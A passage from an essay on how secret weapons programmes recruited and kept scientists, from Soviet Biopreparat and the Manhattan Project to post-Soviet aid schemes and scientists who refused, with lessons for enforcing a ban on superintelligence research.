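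His account of the KGB talk seems more trustworthy than his stories about missiles, because other scientists remembered similar ones.

### "The Americans are lying"

Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on the subject had to attend KGB briefings about a supposed American weapons programme. The KGB argued that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas reports that some who attended found this a crude appeal to patriotism. According to the University of Maryland slides, the briefers never produced any evidence.

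The slides also suggest that managers told different groups different things about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes learned that it existed and were told that their job was to defend the motherland against American cheating. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about it. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles containing the main prohibitions. Alibek, who worked for Biopreparat, did hear about the treaty, perhaps because he was also an army officer.

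In fact President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, and journalists had watched the destruction of its weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former weapons laboratory that the Americans were converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had helped to create the suspicion. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how American intelligence fed Moscow the false claim that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme after Nixon's announcement. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans, and other sources passed on the claim.

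According to the University of Maryland slides, the deception began around 1965 to mislead the Soviet Union about which germs the Americans were testing. The story of a continuing secret programme was added later. In mid-1971, when arms talks were nearly complete, the FBI briefed a group of American diplomats about the operation. One of them saw the danger and alerted the White House's National Security Council, and the operation ended. It is unclear whether anyone tried to correct the lie, and Wellerstein questions whether anyone in Moscow would have believed a correction.

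Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. The Central Committee approved the expansion later in 1971, which is consistent with this. But according to the slides, the American material does not appear in any available Politburo document, or in any account of the scientists' memorandum that proposed the expansion. None of the former insiders had heard of it either. Soviet officials may have needed no prompting. According to Wellerstein's summary of the talk, they assumed the Americans were cheating because they would have cheated themselves.

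The deception probably made little difference in the laboratories, where the KGB was already asking people to believe without evidence that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have seen reports that it had ended. They may have been passing down an excuse they did not believe.

Popov's story suggests that the excuse mattered less as time went on. At first he found the claim about the Americans easy to accept, because the United States had some of the world's best scientists. When he visited England in 1979, he soon suspected that the claim was false, but he stayed in the programme until 1992. In the same interview he says that nobody doubted the official statement, so he may not remember exactly what he believed.

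### When the reason for the atomic bomb disappeared

Manhattan Project scientists also feared an enemy, and with better reason. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had physicists capable of working on a bomb. Many of the project's leading scientists had fled the Nazis or their allies. For them, the fear that Hitler alone would have an atomic bomb was reason enough to join.

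By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The threat of a German bomb had been the original reason for the work, but almost everyone kept working after that threat had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist generally known to have left for that reason.

Others had misgivings and stayed. In July 1945 the project's Chicago laboratory polled about 150 of its scientists on how the United States should use the new weapon against Japan. Only about one in seven wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. Nearly half preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon, and most of the others wanted a demonstration that would hurt nobody. The poll shows that most of these scientists were uneasy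 about how the military planned to use the weapon but were still working at the laboratory. It didn't cover whether anyone wanted to stop work, so we can't tell from it how many had considered leaving.

The Manhattan Project scientists had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, and after years of effort many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Even so, their behaviour resembles Popov's. A belief that persuades someone to join a project may not be needed to keep him there once he has colleagues, a home and half-finished work. Advocates of a ban therefore have much more to gain from correcting a false belief before people join than afterwards.

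Most of the Manhattan Project's workers needed no justification for their work, because they did not know what they were making. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, many of them building or running the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. At Oak Ridge, young women adjusted dials for whole shifts without knowing that their machines were separating uranium. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known that it involved atoms, which would be less than 1% of the workforce. The guess is probably too low, since the scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago knew, but even several thousand informed people would be only a few per cent.

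Compartmentalisation worked well in the factories but much less well among the weapon designers, whom the project could not keep equally ignorant. The army wanted each scientist at Los Alamos to know only his own part of the problem. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that the scientists discuss the work with one another, because he thought they would not solve the problem otherwise.

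### Front companies in South Africa

Project Coast, South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, began in 1981 under the apartheid government. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb wrote its standard history, published by a United Nations research institute in 2002. South Africa had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so the treaty banned its biological weapons work, as it did the Soviet programme.

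The military set up front companies that could recruit civilian scientists as ordinary employers do. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work. A scientist could join what appeared to be a contract research firm and learn later, or never, that its real client was the military.

Those who knew the client was the military were told that the work was defensive. South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces with Soviet and Cuban support, and commanders said they feared chemical attack. As with the Soviet closed legend, this explanation was plausible because part of the work was defensive. Protective clothing has to withstand real poisons, so even a person handling poisons could believe he was protecting soldiers.

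That story could not explain all of the work. In 1998 scientists from the programme testified before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of apartheid. They described preparing poisoned food, drink and cigarettes, apparently for killing individuals. The people who prepared these items could not have believed they were for testing gas masks. They seem to have been a small inner group, as in the larger programmes, but their share of the staff is hard to estimate, because some staff worked only on legitimate contracts and others have reason to play down what they understood.

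### Whom stigma can reach

Stigma has its full effect only on staff who know what they are working on and do not accept an excuse for it. If k is the share of staff who know, and e is the share of those who accept an excuse, the share of staff who feel the full effect is k(1 − e).

At Vector the official value of k was 0.7%. If half of those 30 people believed the KGB, only 15 of the 4,200 employees would have fully felt the world's disapproval of germ weapons. If Domaradskij was right and practically everyone knew, the same assumption gives 2,100. The half is invented, but the gap between 15 and 2,100 shows how much depends on what employees worked out for themselves. The difference may be smaller in practice, because people who suspect the truth can avoid finding out. Someone who would have refused weapons work if it were offered openly might do it for years in a laboratory where nobody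 calls it that.

Managers can also choose whom to tell, and can wait until a scientist has spent years in the programme and proved reliable. Popov described his own progress in roughly this way. The people who learn the full truth are then less likely than most to object.

A small group of people who knew the secret could still be a weakness. If 15 of Vector's 30 insiders had refused to continue, the institute would have lost people who knew how its work fitted together, and their replacements would have had to learn the secret too. We have no evidence that such refusals ever stopped a Soviet institute, and the programme grew for well over a decade after the treaty was signed.

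### Cover stories for an AI project

Much of the work in building a prohibited AI system is the same as in building a permitted one. Engineers keep thousands of chips running, clean data, write software that divides a calculation among many machines, and make models cheaper to use. Since the MIRI draft treaty allows monitored and licensed work, a covert project could tell most of its staff that they worked for an approved data centre, and many of them would have no way to discover that this was false.

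A government could also easily invent a defensive purpose for a secret superintelligence project. It could say that a laboratory was studying what a rival's illegal system could do, or developing safeguards in case another country broke the agreement. Such work would need powerful models and strict secrecy, so the story would explain both. It might even attract researchers who worry about superintelligence and would never knowingly help to build it.

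A covert project could also benefit from people it never hired, as Biopreparat did from the anti-plague scientists. If Barnett is right that many algorithmic innovations need few chips, researchers elsewhere could produce some of them while doing work they believed to be harmless. The project would only need to read their results, though a treaty that also restricted publication would make that harder.

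The people who direct the training are much harder to deceive. Someone who plans a training run knows how many chips it uses and for how long, and can work out whether the total exceeds the treaty's limit. The people who test the finished model can see what it can do. A training run above the limit violates the treaty whatever its stated purpose, unlike a flask of bacteria, which could be meant for a vaccine or a weapon. The project would also face Oppenheimer's difficulty, because researchers trying to invent a better training method need to know how earlier attempts turned out. Engineers less central to the project might also guess a good deal from the size of the electricity supply or the errors they are asked to fix.

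A state might tell the training team that its treaty partners had agreed to a confidential exception, or that its own government had authorised the training run for national defence. A researcher could not easily check either claim. Instead of hiding the work's purpose from the team, the state would have to convince them that the work was allowed.

A secret superintelligence project could also claim, as past weapons programmes did, that the other side is cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could counter this claim. An AI agreement with credible monitoring would make it less believable, and AI researchers, who read the same papers and attend the same conferences as their foreign colleagues, would be harder to mislead than Soviet biologists were. Still, direct evidence may not dispel suspicion, since the Soviet health minister walked through a disused American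 weapons laboratory and was unimpressed. A government that bluffed about its own secret AI work to frighten a rival would repeat the mistake that Garthoff describes and make it easier for the rival to recruit scientists.

If the people in charge of training are convinced that their own team has solved the safety problem, they may not need to believe anything about another country to justify the work. No foreign inspection could prove them wrong about their own team's solution.

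## Pay, hardship and coercion in recruitment

A recruit who knows what the work is for and thinks it is wrong may still take the job if he has nothing better. Employers can therefore hire for such work at lower pay when people's alternatives get worse, even if nobody's moral views change.

Soviet weapons scientists went through such a change within a few years. They had some of the best living conditions in the country until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Western governments worried about where they would go next, and social scientists asked them about their plans.

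### From privilege to hardship

In the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet government built closed cities for its nuclear weapons work, far from other large towns. The cities did not appear on maps. Outsiders needed a pass to enter, and residents needed permission to leave. In return, residents were paid more than people elsewhere, usually got free housing, and had a better choice of food and consumer goods. The introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a survey report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that these conditions attracted top graduates from the country's most prestigious universities.

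Privileges like these cost the state little, because they only had to be attractive compared with the poverty around them. They also made it hard to quit, since a scientist who left the city would lose his home as well as his job.

After 1991 the Russian government cut its nuclear funding, and nuclear specialists sometimes went months without pay. Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises about their living conditions and whether they wanted to leave.

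| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. The nuclear staff were less keen to leave than the missile staff, though they should have been keener if hardship were the only motive. The wording of the questions may explain some of this. Long isolation may also have left the nuclear cities with people who had few contacts elsewhere, or who found it hard to imagine living abroad after a career spent guarding secrets.

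Among the missile specialists, 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities said he did not mind where he worked as long as he got paid, since "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing". The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) similarly mentions scientists who thought it better to work for a foreign weapons programme than to join organised crime. Hardship seems to have made weapons work more morally acceptable as well as more financially attractive, because scientists were comparing it with crime rather than with a university post.

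### One scientist in five

Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, ran the best-known survey of this kind in 2002 and 2003. They questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, meaning North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

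Ball gave more detail in a lecture, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises. Overall, 21% would consider going. Women, older scientists, and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it. Scientists who had done weapons research were as likely to consider it as those who had not.

That last result is a little surprising. If weapons programmes mostly attract the people who mind the work least, as economists' experiments with immoral jobs would suggest, their former staff should be more willing to do it again. Perhaps this selection was weak in Soviet programmes because so many recruits did not know what they were joining. Weapons scientists may also have been more loyal to Russia, which could have offset a greater tolerance for the work. The survey data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out scientists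 at the Ministry of Atomic Energy's institutes, an important group, because the ministry refused to let the researchers in.

The age difference matters more for AI, a field with many young researchers. A later analysis of the same 602 scientists, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that most of the variation in their sense of social responsibility was associated with age. Younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views. Since Ball and Gerber surveyed everyone at about the same time, we can't tell whether scientists feel more responsible as they age or whether the generation that began its career in the 1990s was different.

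The 21% also overstates how many would have knowingly made weapons. It counts scientists who would consider working in those countries, where research in their fields might involve weapons. A physicist could say yes while thinking of a teaching job in Tehran. But some scientists who would have gone were probably reluctant to admit it.

### Did Western money change their minds?

Half of the scientists in the survey had received a Western grant. Of these recipients, 12% would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without a grant. (Two halves at 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, not 21%, so Ball probably weighted or adjusted some of these figures.) Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole difference, funders changed one answer for about every eight scientists they supported.

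Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points between groups of about 300 people each. But the scientists who got Western grants may already have been different from the others. Someone who speaks English and admires American science is more likely to apply for American money and less likely to want to move to North Korea. Ball and Gerber knew the scientists' age, sex and place of residence, but adjusting for these can't remove a difference in attitudes that existed before the grant.

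The 12% of scientists in the sample who applied for a Western grant and did not get one are a useful check, because they too had looked to the West for help. Ball put them in the group at 25%. If they were as willing to go as people who had never applied, then wanting a grant does not explain why the recipients differed. But there were only about 72 of them, too few for a precise estimate, and funders may have rejected the applicants with the fewest Western contacts.

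*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), the survey team's conference paper, reports that grants from Russian funders did not make scientists less willing to go. If grants worked simply by making it easier to stay at home, Russian grants should have helped too. Western grants may have been larger, or contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered more than the money. Western grants may also have gone mainly to people who were never going to leave.

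Grant recipients who depended on American money might also have hesitated to tell an interviewer that they were considering work in Iran. The State Department programme that funded many of the grants had paid for the survey, and Congress had barred a sister programme from funding any scientist found to have discussed weapons work with a country of concern.

Better evidence on the effects of grants comes from scientists who mostly had no connection to weapons. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who just met the publication requirement with those who just missed it. The two groups should have been nearly identical apart from the money, so the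 money probably caused any later differences between them.

The $500 grant kept people in science, especially outside Moscow, where they had fewer other options, and roughly doubled their publications. Its effect on emigration was less clear, but it seems to have discouraged scientists from leaving only in Moscow. A further grant of $1,000, which the highest-ranked scientists shared with their teams, seems to have helped people emigrate, probably because they kept publishing and so stayed attractive to foreign employers. Most of these emigrants went to ordinary research jobs, so Ganguli's results do not show whether grants kept anyone out of a weapons programme. They do make it plausible that a small, well-timed payment could change a scientist's career, as Ball and Gerber's explanation requires.

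### Few of them went

Far fewer scientists are known to have gone to such countries than the surveys might suggest. By 2001 Tikhonov's publishers knew of one attempt by a large group, in 1992, when the authorities took missile specialists from the city of Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. The publishers had no firm evidence of any others.

Iran tried hard to hire Soviet biologists. A 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology cited press reports that Iranian officials had offered as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists at the old weapons institutes earned about $100 and often did not receive even that. Most refused, but Russian scientists knew of at least five colleagues who had gone to Iran. Biopreparat had employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers, so if a fifth of them had been willing to consider such a move, that would have been 1,800 people.

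The known cases are a minimum, since a scientist hired for secret work would be unlikely to announce it. Many willing people also never received an offer. Igor Domaradskij, the Soviet plague specialist, wrote that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, which did not reply.

Even so, the refusals suggest that a very large pay rise often fails to persuade people. The article attributes the refusals to Russians' reluctance to leave their family and friends for an unfamiliar country. That reluctance would be an obstacle for a cartel, or for a state trying to hire foreigners. But a government running a secret project at home wouldn't need its researchers to emigrate, so the small number who went to Iran is weak evidence of how many would join such a project.

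### Suppliers who stayed at home

A weapons programme can also pay people who never join it. The same article raised the concern that Russian scientists might be "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign programmes by email while keeping their jobs.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran the best-documented business of this kind. From the late 1980s until 2003, his network sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It relied on foreign engineers and traders, some of whom Khan had known for decades. They included the German engineer Gotthard Lerch and the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, who worked with his two sons. A Malaysian factory made parts for Libya, and its managers said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

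The Europeans who helped Libya's dictatorship try to get a nuclear weapon had no national cause to serve there, and money appears to have been the main attraction. They could live comfortably at home and tell themselves that they were selling industrial parts. Their legal risks were also modest. A German court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in 2008, and the Tinners spent time in custody but did not have to return to prison after their convictions in 2012.

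Paying suppliers was not always enough. Libya bought much of what it needed for an enrichment plant but still had no working plant when it gave up the project in 2003. A covert AI project would find outside help easier to use than Libya did, because a consultant can send code and advice without shipping anything through a port. The consultant might not know who the client was, or might choose not to ask.

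### Paying scientists to stay

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre in Kyiv followed. The centres paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. The scientists could keep their existing jobs. The money went straight to their personal bank accounts, so their institutes could not divert it.

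The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. A scientist who spent four and a half months a year on the centres' projects would have earned about $2,000, less than half of what Iran was reportedly offering for a month. The centres did not have to match Iran's offers, because their grants let scientists stay at home.

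A National Research Council study argued that American offers needed above all to guarantee a reliable income over several years. The centres did not quite provide this. GAO found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for four and a half months or less, some for only a few days. Auditors had no right to check what the scientists did for the rest of the year. The projects employed about 6,500 senior scientists that year, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union, or about 9% to 22%.

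The centres could fund only people the host government was willing to put forward. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence submitted no proposals, so the programme did not reach some of the scientists who most worried the US government.

A sister programme at the US Department of Energy was meant to stop weapons experts from selling their skills. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined its payments to about 6,450 people and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists, so the programme was also helping those institutes to train the weapons experts' successors.

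None of these reviews could establish how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without the aid. In Senate testimony, also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO said that the effect of aid on scientists' motivations was inherently difficult to assess. *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* shows that the White House graded the State Department's programme "Moderately Effective" in 2004 and scored its results at 60%. The next year, more than a decade after the payments had started, officials began looking for ways to monitor the programme's effect on scientists' attitudes.

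The centres probably did some good at a low price. The United States appropriated $227 million for them from 1994 to 2001, and a hostile programme that hired even a few experts could have saved years of work. The centres also gave Western governments regular contact with people they would otherwise have lost track of.

This contact makes the centres an attractive precedent for a treaty on superintelligence. The notes to *Article IX* of the draft treaty in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention the Moscow centre. The article would have each country punish restricted research and keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. An international body could also interview people who used to do such research and monitor where they live and work. A researcher with a decent civilian salary has much more reason to cooperate with this than one who has lost his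 career. But Article IX provides only monitoring and penalties, not jobs.

A government that meant to cheat could also misuse these arrangements. They would give it an official list of the people who knew how to do the forbidden work, and an agency whose duties included staying on good terms with researchers whose own work was close to it.

### Prison and the threat of it

A state that fails to attract scientists can force them to work. From the 1930s to the early 1950s, the Soviet secret police ran prison laboratories, known as sharashki, for arrested scientists and engineers. The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937. As a prisoner, he led a team of fellow prisoners in designing the Tu-2, a successful bomber. Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, spent months in a labour camp in the far north-east before joining Tupolev's team. Korolev later led the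 work on the rocket that launched Sputnik.

The sharashki show that people can do good creative work in prison, but not that force can overcome a moral objection. Tupolev and Korolev had done the same kind of work before their arrest, and they seem to have had no objection to designing aircraft for their country. They also had strong incentives. Prisoners in a sharashka had enough food and warm beds, and they could be sent back to a camp if they failed or freed if they succeeded. The arrests probably harmed the Soviet Union far more than the prison laboratories helped it. The police had shot the director and deputy director of Korolev's rocket institute.

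Iraq used prison against two scientists who knew each other well. Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist trained in Britain and Canada, was a senior adviser to the country's atomic energy commission. The police arrested him in December 1979, apparently in part because the government suspected him of sympathy with the Shia opposition, and tortured him. By his account, officials then offered to release him if he helped build a nuclear weapon. He refused and spent 11 years in prison, mostly in solitary confinement, until he escaped during the Gulf War in 1991.

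Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, protested to the government about Shahristani's arrest. The authorities detained him too, for about 20 months. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Jafar was released later that year and then took charge of a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Accounts differ on how badly Jafar's captors treated him, and both men described their choices long afterwards, when they had reputations to consider. Fear may well have persuaded Jafar, but the Israeli attack had also given him a patriotic reason to do the work, and he has since presented the weapons programme as a response to the attack. Shahristani's case is easier to interpret because he kept refusing through torture and a decade of solitary confinement. Some people, then, would have refused any salary too.

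Threats work best on jobs where a supervisor can see whether the worker is trying. A guard can count the bricks a prisoner lays, but he can't tell whether a physicist has kept his best idea to himself. Many experiments fail even when everyone is doing their best, so a reluctant researcher can easily hide a lack of effort. Jafar's programme had produced no weapon by 1991, but it had enough other difficulties that we can't attribute this to coercion.

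AI research would be easier to supervise in some ways. A manager can read a researcher's code, rerun his experiments and test the finished model. Coercion might therefore get competent engineering out of unwilling researchers, but it would be less likely to produce a new training method. An unwilling expert could also do a lot of harm, so a government would take a serious risk by forcing someone to work on the safeguards of a system that its own officials could not fully understand.

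### What a ban would do to researchers' alternatives

A ban on superintelligence would take away the best job that many AI researchers have ever had. In the earlier example, where the project's net pay advantage was 2, stigma cut the number of willing recruits from 1,000 to 250 out of 5,000. Suppose the ban also makes each researcher's best lawful job worth 2 less. The project's advantage doubles to 4, and 500 people accept. If the loss is 6 instead, the advantage rises to 8 and all 1,000 accept, as many as without the stigma. These numbers are invented, but they show why estimates that consider only stigma and punishment may underestimate how many researchers would join.

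Frontier AI researchers would face a very different loss from scientists in Russia. They are among the best-paid employees in the world, and many have savings, so few would have to choose between a covert project and low-paid work. They would mainly lose the chance to work on the problems that interest them most, with the computing power those problems require. Some would hardly miss this, but others may value it more than money, and a covert project would be one of the few places that could still offer it.

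Researchers who expect a conditional ban to end in five years would have a reason to wait, since joining a secret project could shut them out of the lawful field afterwards. That reason would weaken if the conditions for lifting the ban came to look impossible to meet.

Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. Salaries of $500,000 for 5,000 people would cost $2.5 billion a year, far more than the science centres ever spent but affordable for a coalition led by the United States and China. Most of the money would go to people who would never have joined a covert project, as some of the centres' money probably did in Russia. Choosing the work is harder. Work close to frontier research will keep the researchers content, but it will also keep their skills fresh for a covert employer and may train new people. The best researchers may not want work that is too far from the frontier.

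A covert employer would probably find recruitment easiest in the first few years after a ban. Thousands of skilled people would lose their jobs on the day it took effect, and many of them would still see nothing wrong with their old work, since a strong taboo might take a generation to form. A programme of alternative work would therefore do the most good if it were ready before the ban began. The Moscow centre did not make its first grants until more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

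## Scientists who refused, alone and together

Some scientists refuse weapons work whatever an employer offers or threatens, as Hussain al-Shahristani did in an Iraqi prison. But a ban can work as its advocates hope only if such refusals leave a programme short of staff. The usual objection is that somebody else will take the job.

Max Planck, the most senior figure in German physics, made a version of this objection in 1933, when the chemist Otto Hahn wanted eminent professors to protest together against the Nazi dismissal of Jewish academics. According to Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021), Planck answered that if 30 professors protested, 150 others would declare their support for Hitler by the next day because they wanted the jobs.

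Planck was talking about ordinary university posts, for which Germany had plenty of candidates. The replacement argument ought to be weaker when a weapons programme needs a skill that few people have, when scientists refuse together, or when they use their refusal to turn politicians against the programme. The evidence is better for some of these cases than for others.

### Two answers to Fritz Haber

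Hahn had faced his own choice in 1915, when Fritz Haber, who directed a chemistry institute in Berlin, was recruiting scientists for the German army's new gas units. Hahn objected that gas would violate the Hague Convention. By Hahn's later account, Haber replied that the French had already used gas and that it would save lives by ending the war sooner. By July Hahn was monitoring gas attacks on the Eastern Front. He wrote in his autobiography that he felt "profoundly ashamed" when he saw Russian soldiers dying of the gas, and that he tried to save them with his own breathing equipment, but he stayed in the gas service.

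Haber also approached Max Born, a theoretical physicist, who refused. Born later explained that people had always regarded poison as a murderer's weapon, and that an army which accepted it would soon accept anything. He objected to this weapon but not to the war, and spent much of the war in Berlin working for the army on a way to locate enemy guns by their sound. The refusal seems to have done little harm to his career. He became a full professor at Frankfurt in 1919 and later won a Nobel Prize.

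Haber hardly needed him, because one theoretical physicist made no difference to Germany's chemical industry, which was the world's leader. Haber's institute switched to military research "without noticeable resistance" (Friedrich and James, 2017, *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*). The physicists James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Hans Geiger served in the gas units alongside Hahn. The institute employed 1,500 people by the end of 1917 and 2,000 by the end of the war, most of them support staff.

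### Refusing the atomic bomb

Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-time collaborator, had better reason to think her refusal might matter, because she and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. In 1943 the British invited her to join their team at Los Alamos. She was a refugee in Stockholm, with little equipment and a poor relationship with the head of her laboratory. She replied that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Accepting would have ended her isolation and put her among friends, including Frisch, who went.

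Franco Rasetti had worked in Rome with Enrico Fermi on the experiments that led towards fission, so he too had rare experience. After he emigrated to Quebec, the British and Canadian atomic project in Montreal approached him, but he refused because he believed no good could come of such a weapon. The bomb disgusted him so much that he gradually left physics to study fossils and alpine plants. He became a respected authority on both, but few scientists would give up their field so calmly.

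Joseph Rotblat is the only one of these refusers who first joined a bomb project and then left. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, he dates his doubts to March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory, and thousands of Russians were dying every day for the same cause. Once the threat of a German bomb had gone, he asked to go home to Britain.

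The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe, but the agents had invented conversations and given dates for them that he could easily disprove. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had vanished on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

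Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His departure turned out well for him, but he could not have counted on that when he was suspected of spying during a war.

Some colleagues told Rotblat that they too thought the project should have stopped when the German threat ended. They stayed because they feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers. They might have left as a group, but Rotblat had been ordered to keep quiet and so could not organise them. Secrecy therefore protects a programme both by hiding it from outsiders and by keeping insiders with doubts from finding out how many others share them.

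### A mathematician's letter and a physicist's quarrel with Beria

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked during the Second World War on predicting the flight of aircraft so that guns could hit them. After the war, an engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947. He wrote that guided missiles could only be used to kill civilians indiscriminately, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He admitted that the engineer could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, so withholding it was only a protest. Wiener gave up military research money but kept his professorship.

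Pyotr Kapitsa suffered more for refusing, and his reasons are harder to establish. He was one of the Soviet Union's best physicists and sat on the committee that oversaw its bomb project after August 1945. Within months he wrote to Stalin asking to leave. He complained that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who headed the committee, did not understand physics and treated scientists badly, and he argued that the Soviet Union should look for its own cheaper route to a bomb instead of copying the Americans. Stalin let him go, but in 1946 Kapitsa lost the institute he had founded. He spent several years working in a makeshift laboratory at his country house.

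Kapitsa's case is weak evidence that stigma deters anyone. Admirers later said he refused to build the bomb on principle, but his letters to Stalin contain no moral objection and read more like a proud man's complaints about a bad boss. Putting a moral objection in writing to Stalin would have endangered his life, so he may have had both motives.

### Who did the work instead

| Refuser | Who did the work | What happened to the programme |
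|---|---|---|
| Born | Haber's staff, including Hahn | Gas attacks continued until 1918 |
| Meitner | Frisch and the rest of the British team | The first bomb test took place in July 1945 |
| Rasetti | Other physicists in Montreal, including Bruno Pontecorvo, also from Fermi's Rome group | The project's first reactor started in September 1945 |
| Rotblat | His remaining colleagues at Los Alamos | The test came less than seven months after he left |
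| Wiener | Other engineers, some of them at MIT | The United States built long-range missiles in the 1950s |
| Kapitsa | Igor Kurchatov led the project, and Anatoly Alexandrov took over the institute | The first Soviet test took place in August 1949 |

No one has shown that any of these refusals delayed a programme. A delay of a few weeks would be almost impossible to detect, because we can't know how fast the work would have gone with Meitner or Kapitsa taking part. But any delay was small enough for a determined state to absorb.

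The invented example of 5,000 researchers helps to explain why. Under a ban, 250 of them would be willing to join a project that offered a net pay advantage of 2, and the project needs only 150. A hundred of the 250 could change their minds before the project had to improve its offer. If one more did, a slightly better offer would attract a replacement.

Suppose instead that only 20 of the 5,000 can plan the largest training runs, and the project needs three of them. If 5% accept, as before, it can expect to get one. To attract three, it would have to triple the pay advantage to 6. That is a steep increase, but the project would pay it to only three people. Scarcity stops a project only if nearly everyone with the skill refuses whatever the pay, and the project can't train somebody else in time.

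A refusal can also come too late. *The Scientist*'s *So They Say* reported that Peter Hagelstein, the architect of an X-ray laser that inspired Reagan's missile-defence programme, had resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Hardly anyone else had his skills, but by then his colleagues knew how his design worked, and the laboratory pursued the idea for several more years without producing a weapon. An AI researcher who resigns after a training method works similarly leaves the code behind, so refusing before the discovery would harm a project more.

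Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, took the replacement argument more seriously than most. He gave up a military research grant around 1970 and later stopped teaching physics and engineering majors. He and Paul Selvin argued in the activist magazine Science for the People that universities may help the military more by training its future staff than by doing its research. Refusing to train replacements is a logical response, but one teacher's students can usually find another. The refusal would work only if the whole profession took part, and it would also stop students from learning skills they need for harmless work.

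### Eighteen physicists in West Germany

Hahn and Born finally gave the same answer in 1957, when they and sixteen other leading West German nuclear researchers, including Werner Heisenberg, publicly refused to take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the West German army and had described them as little more than improved artillery. The researchers published a declaration opposing this on 12 April. Several of the signatories had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project.

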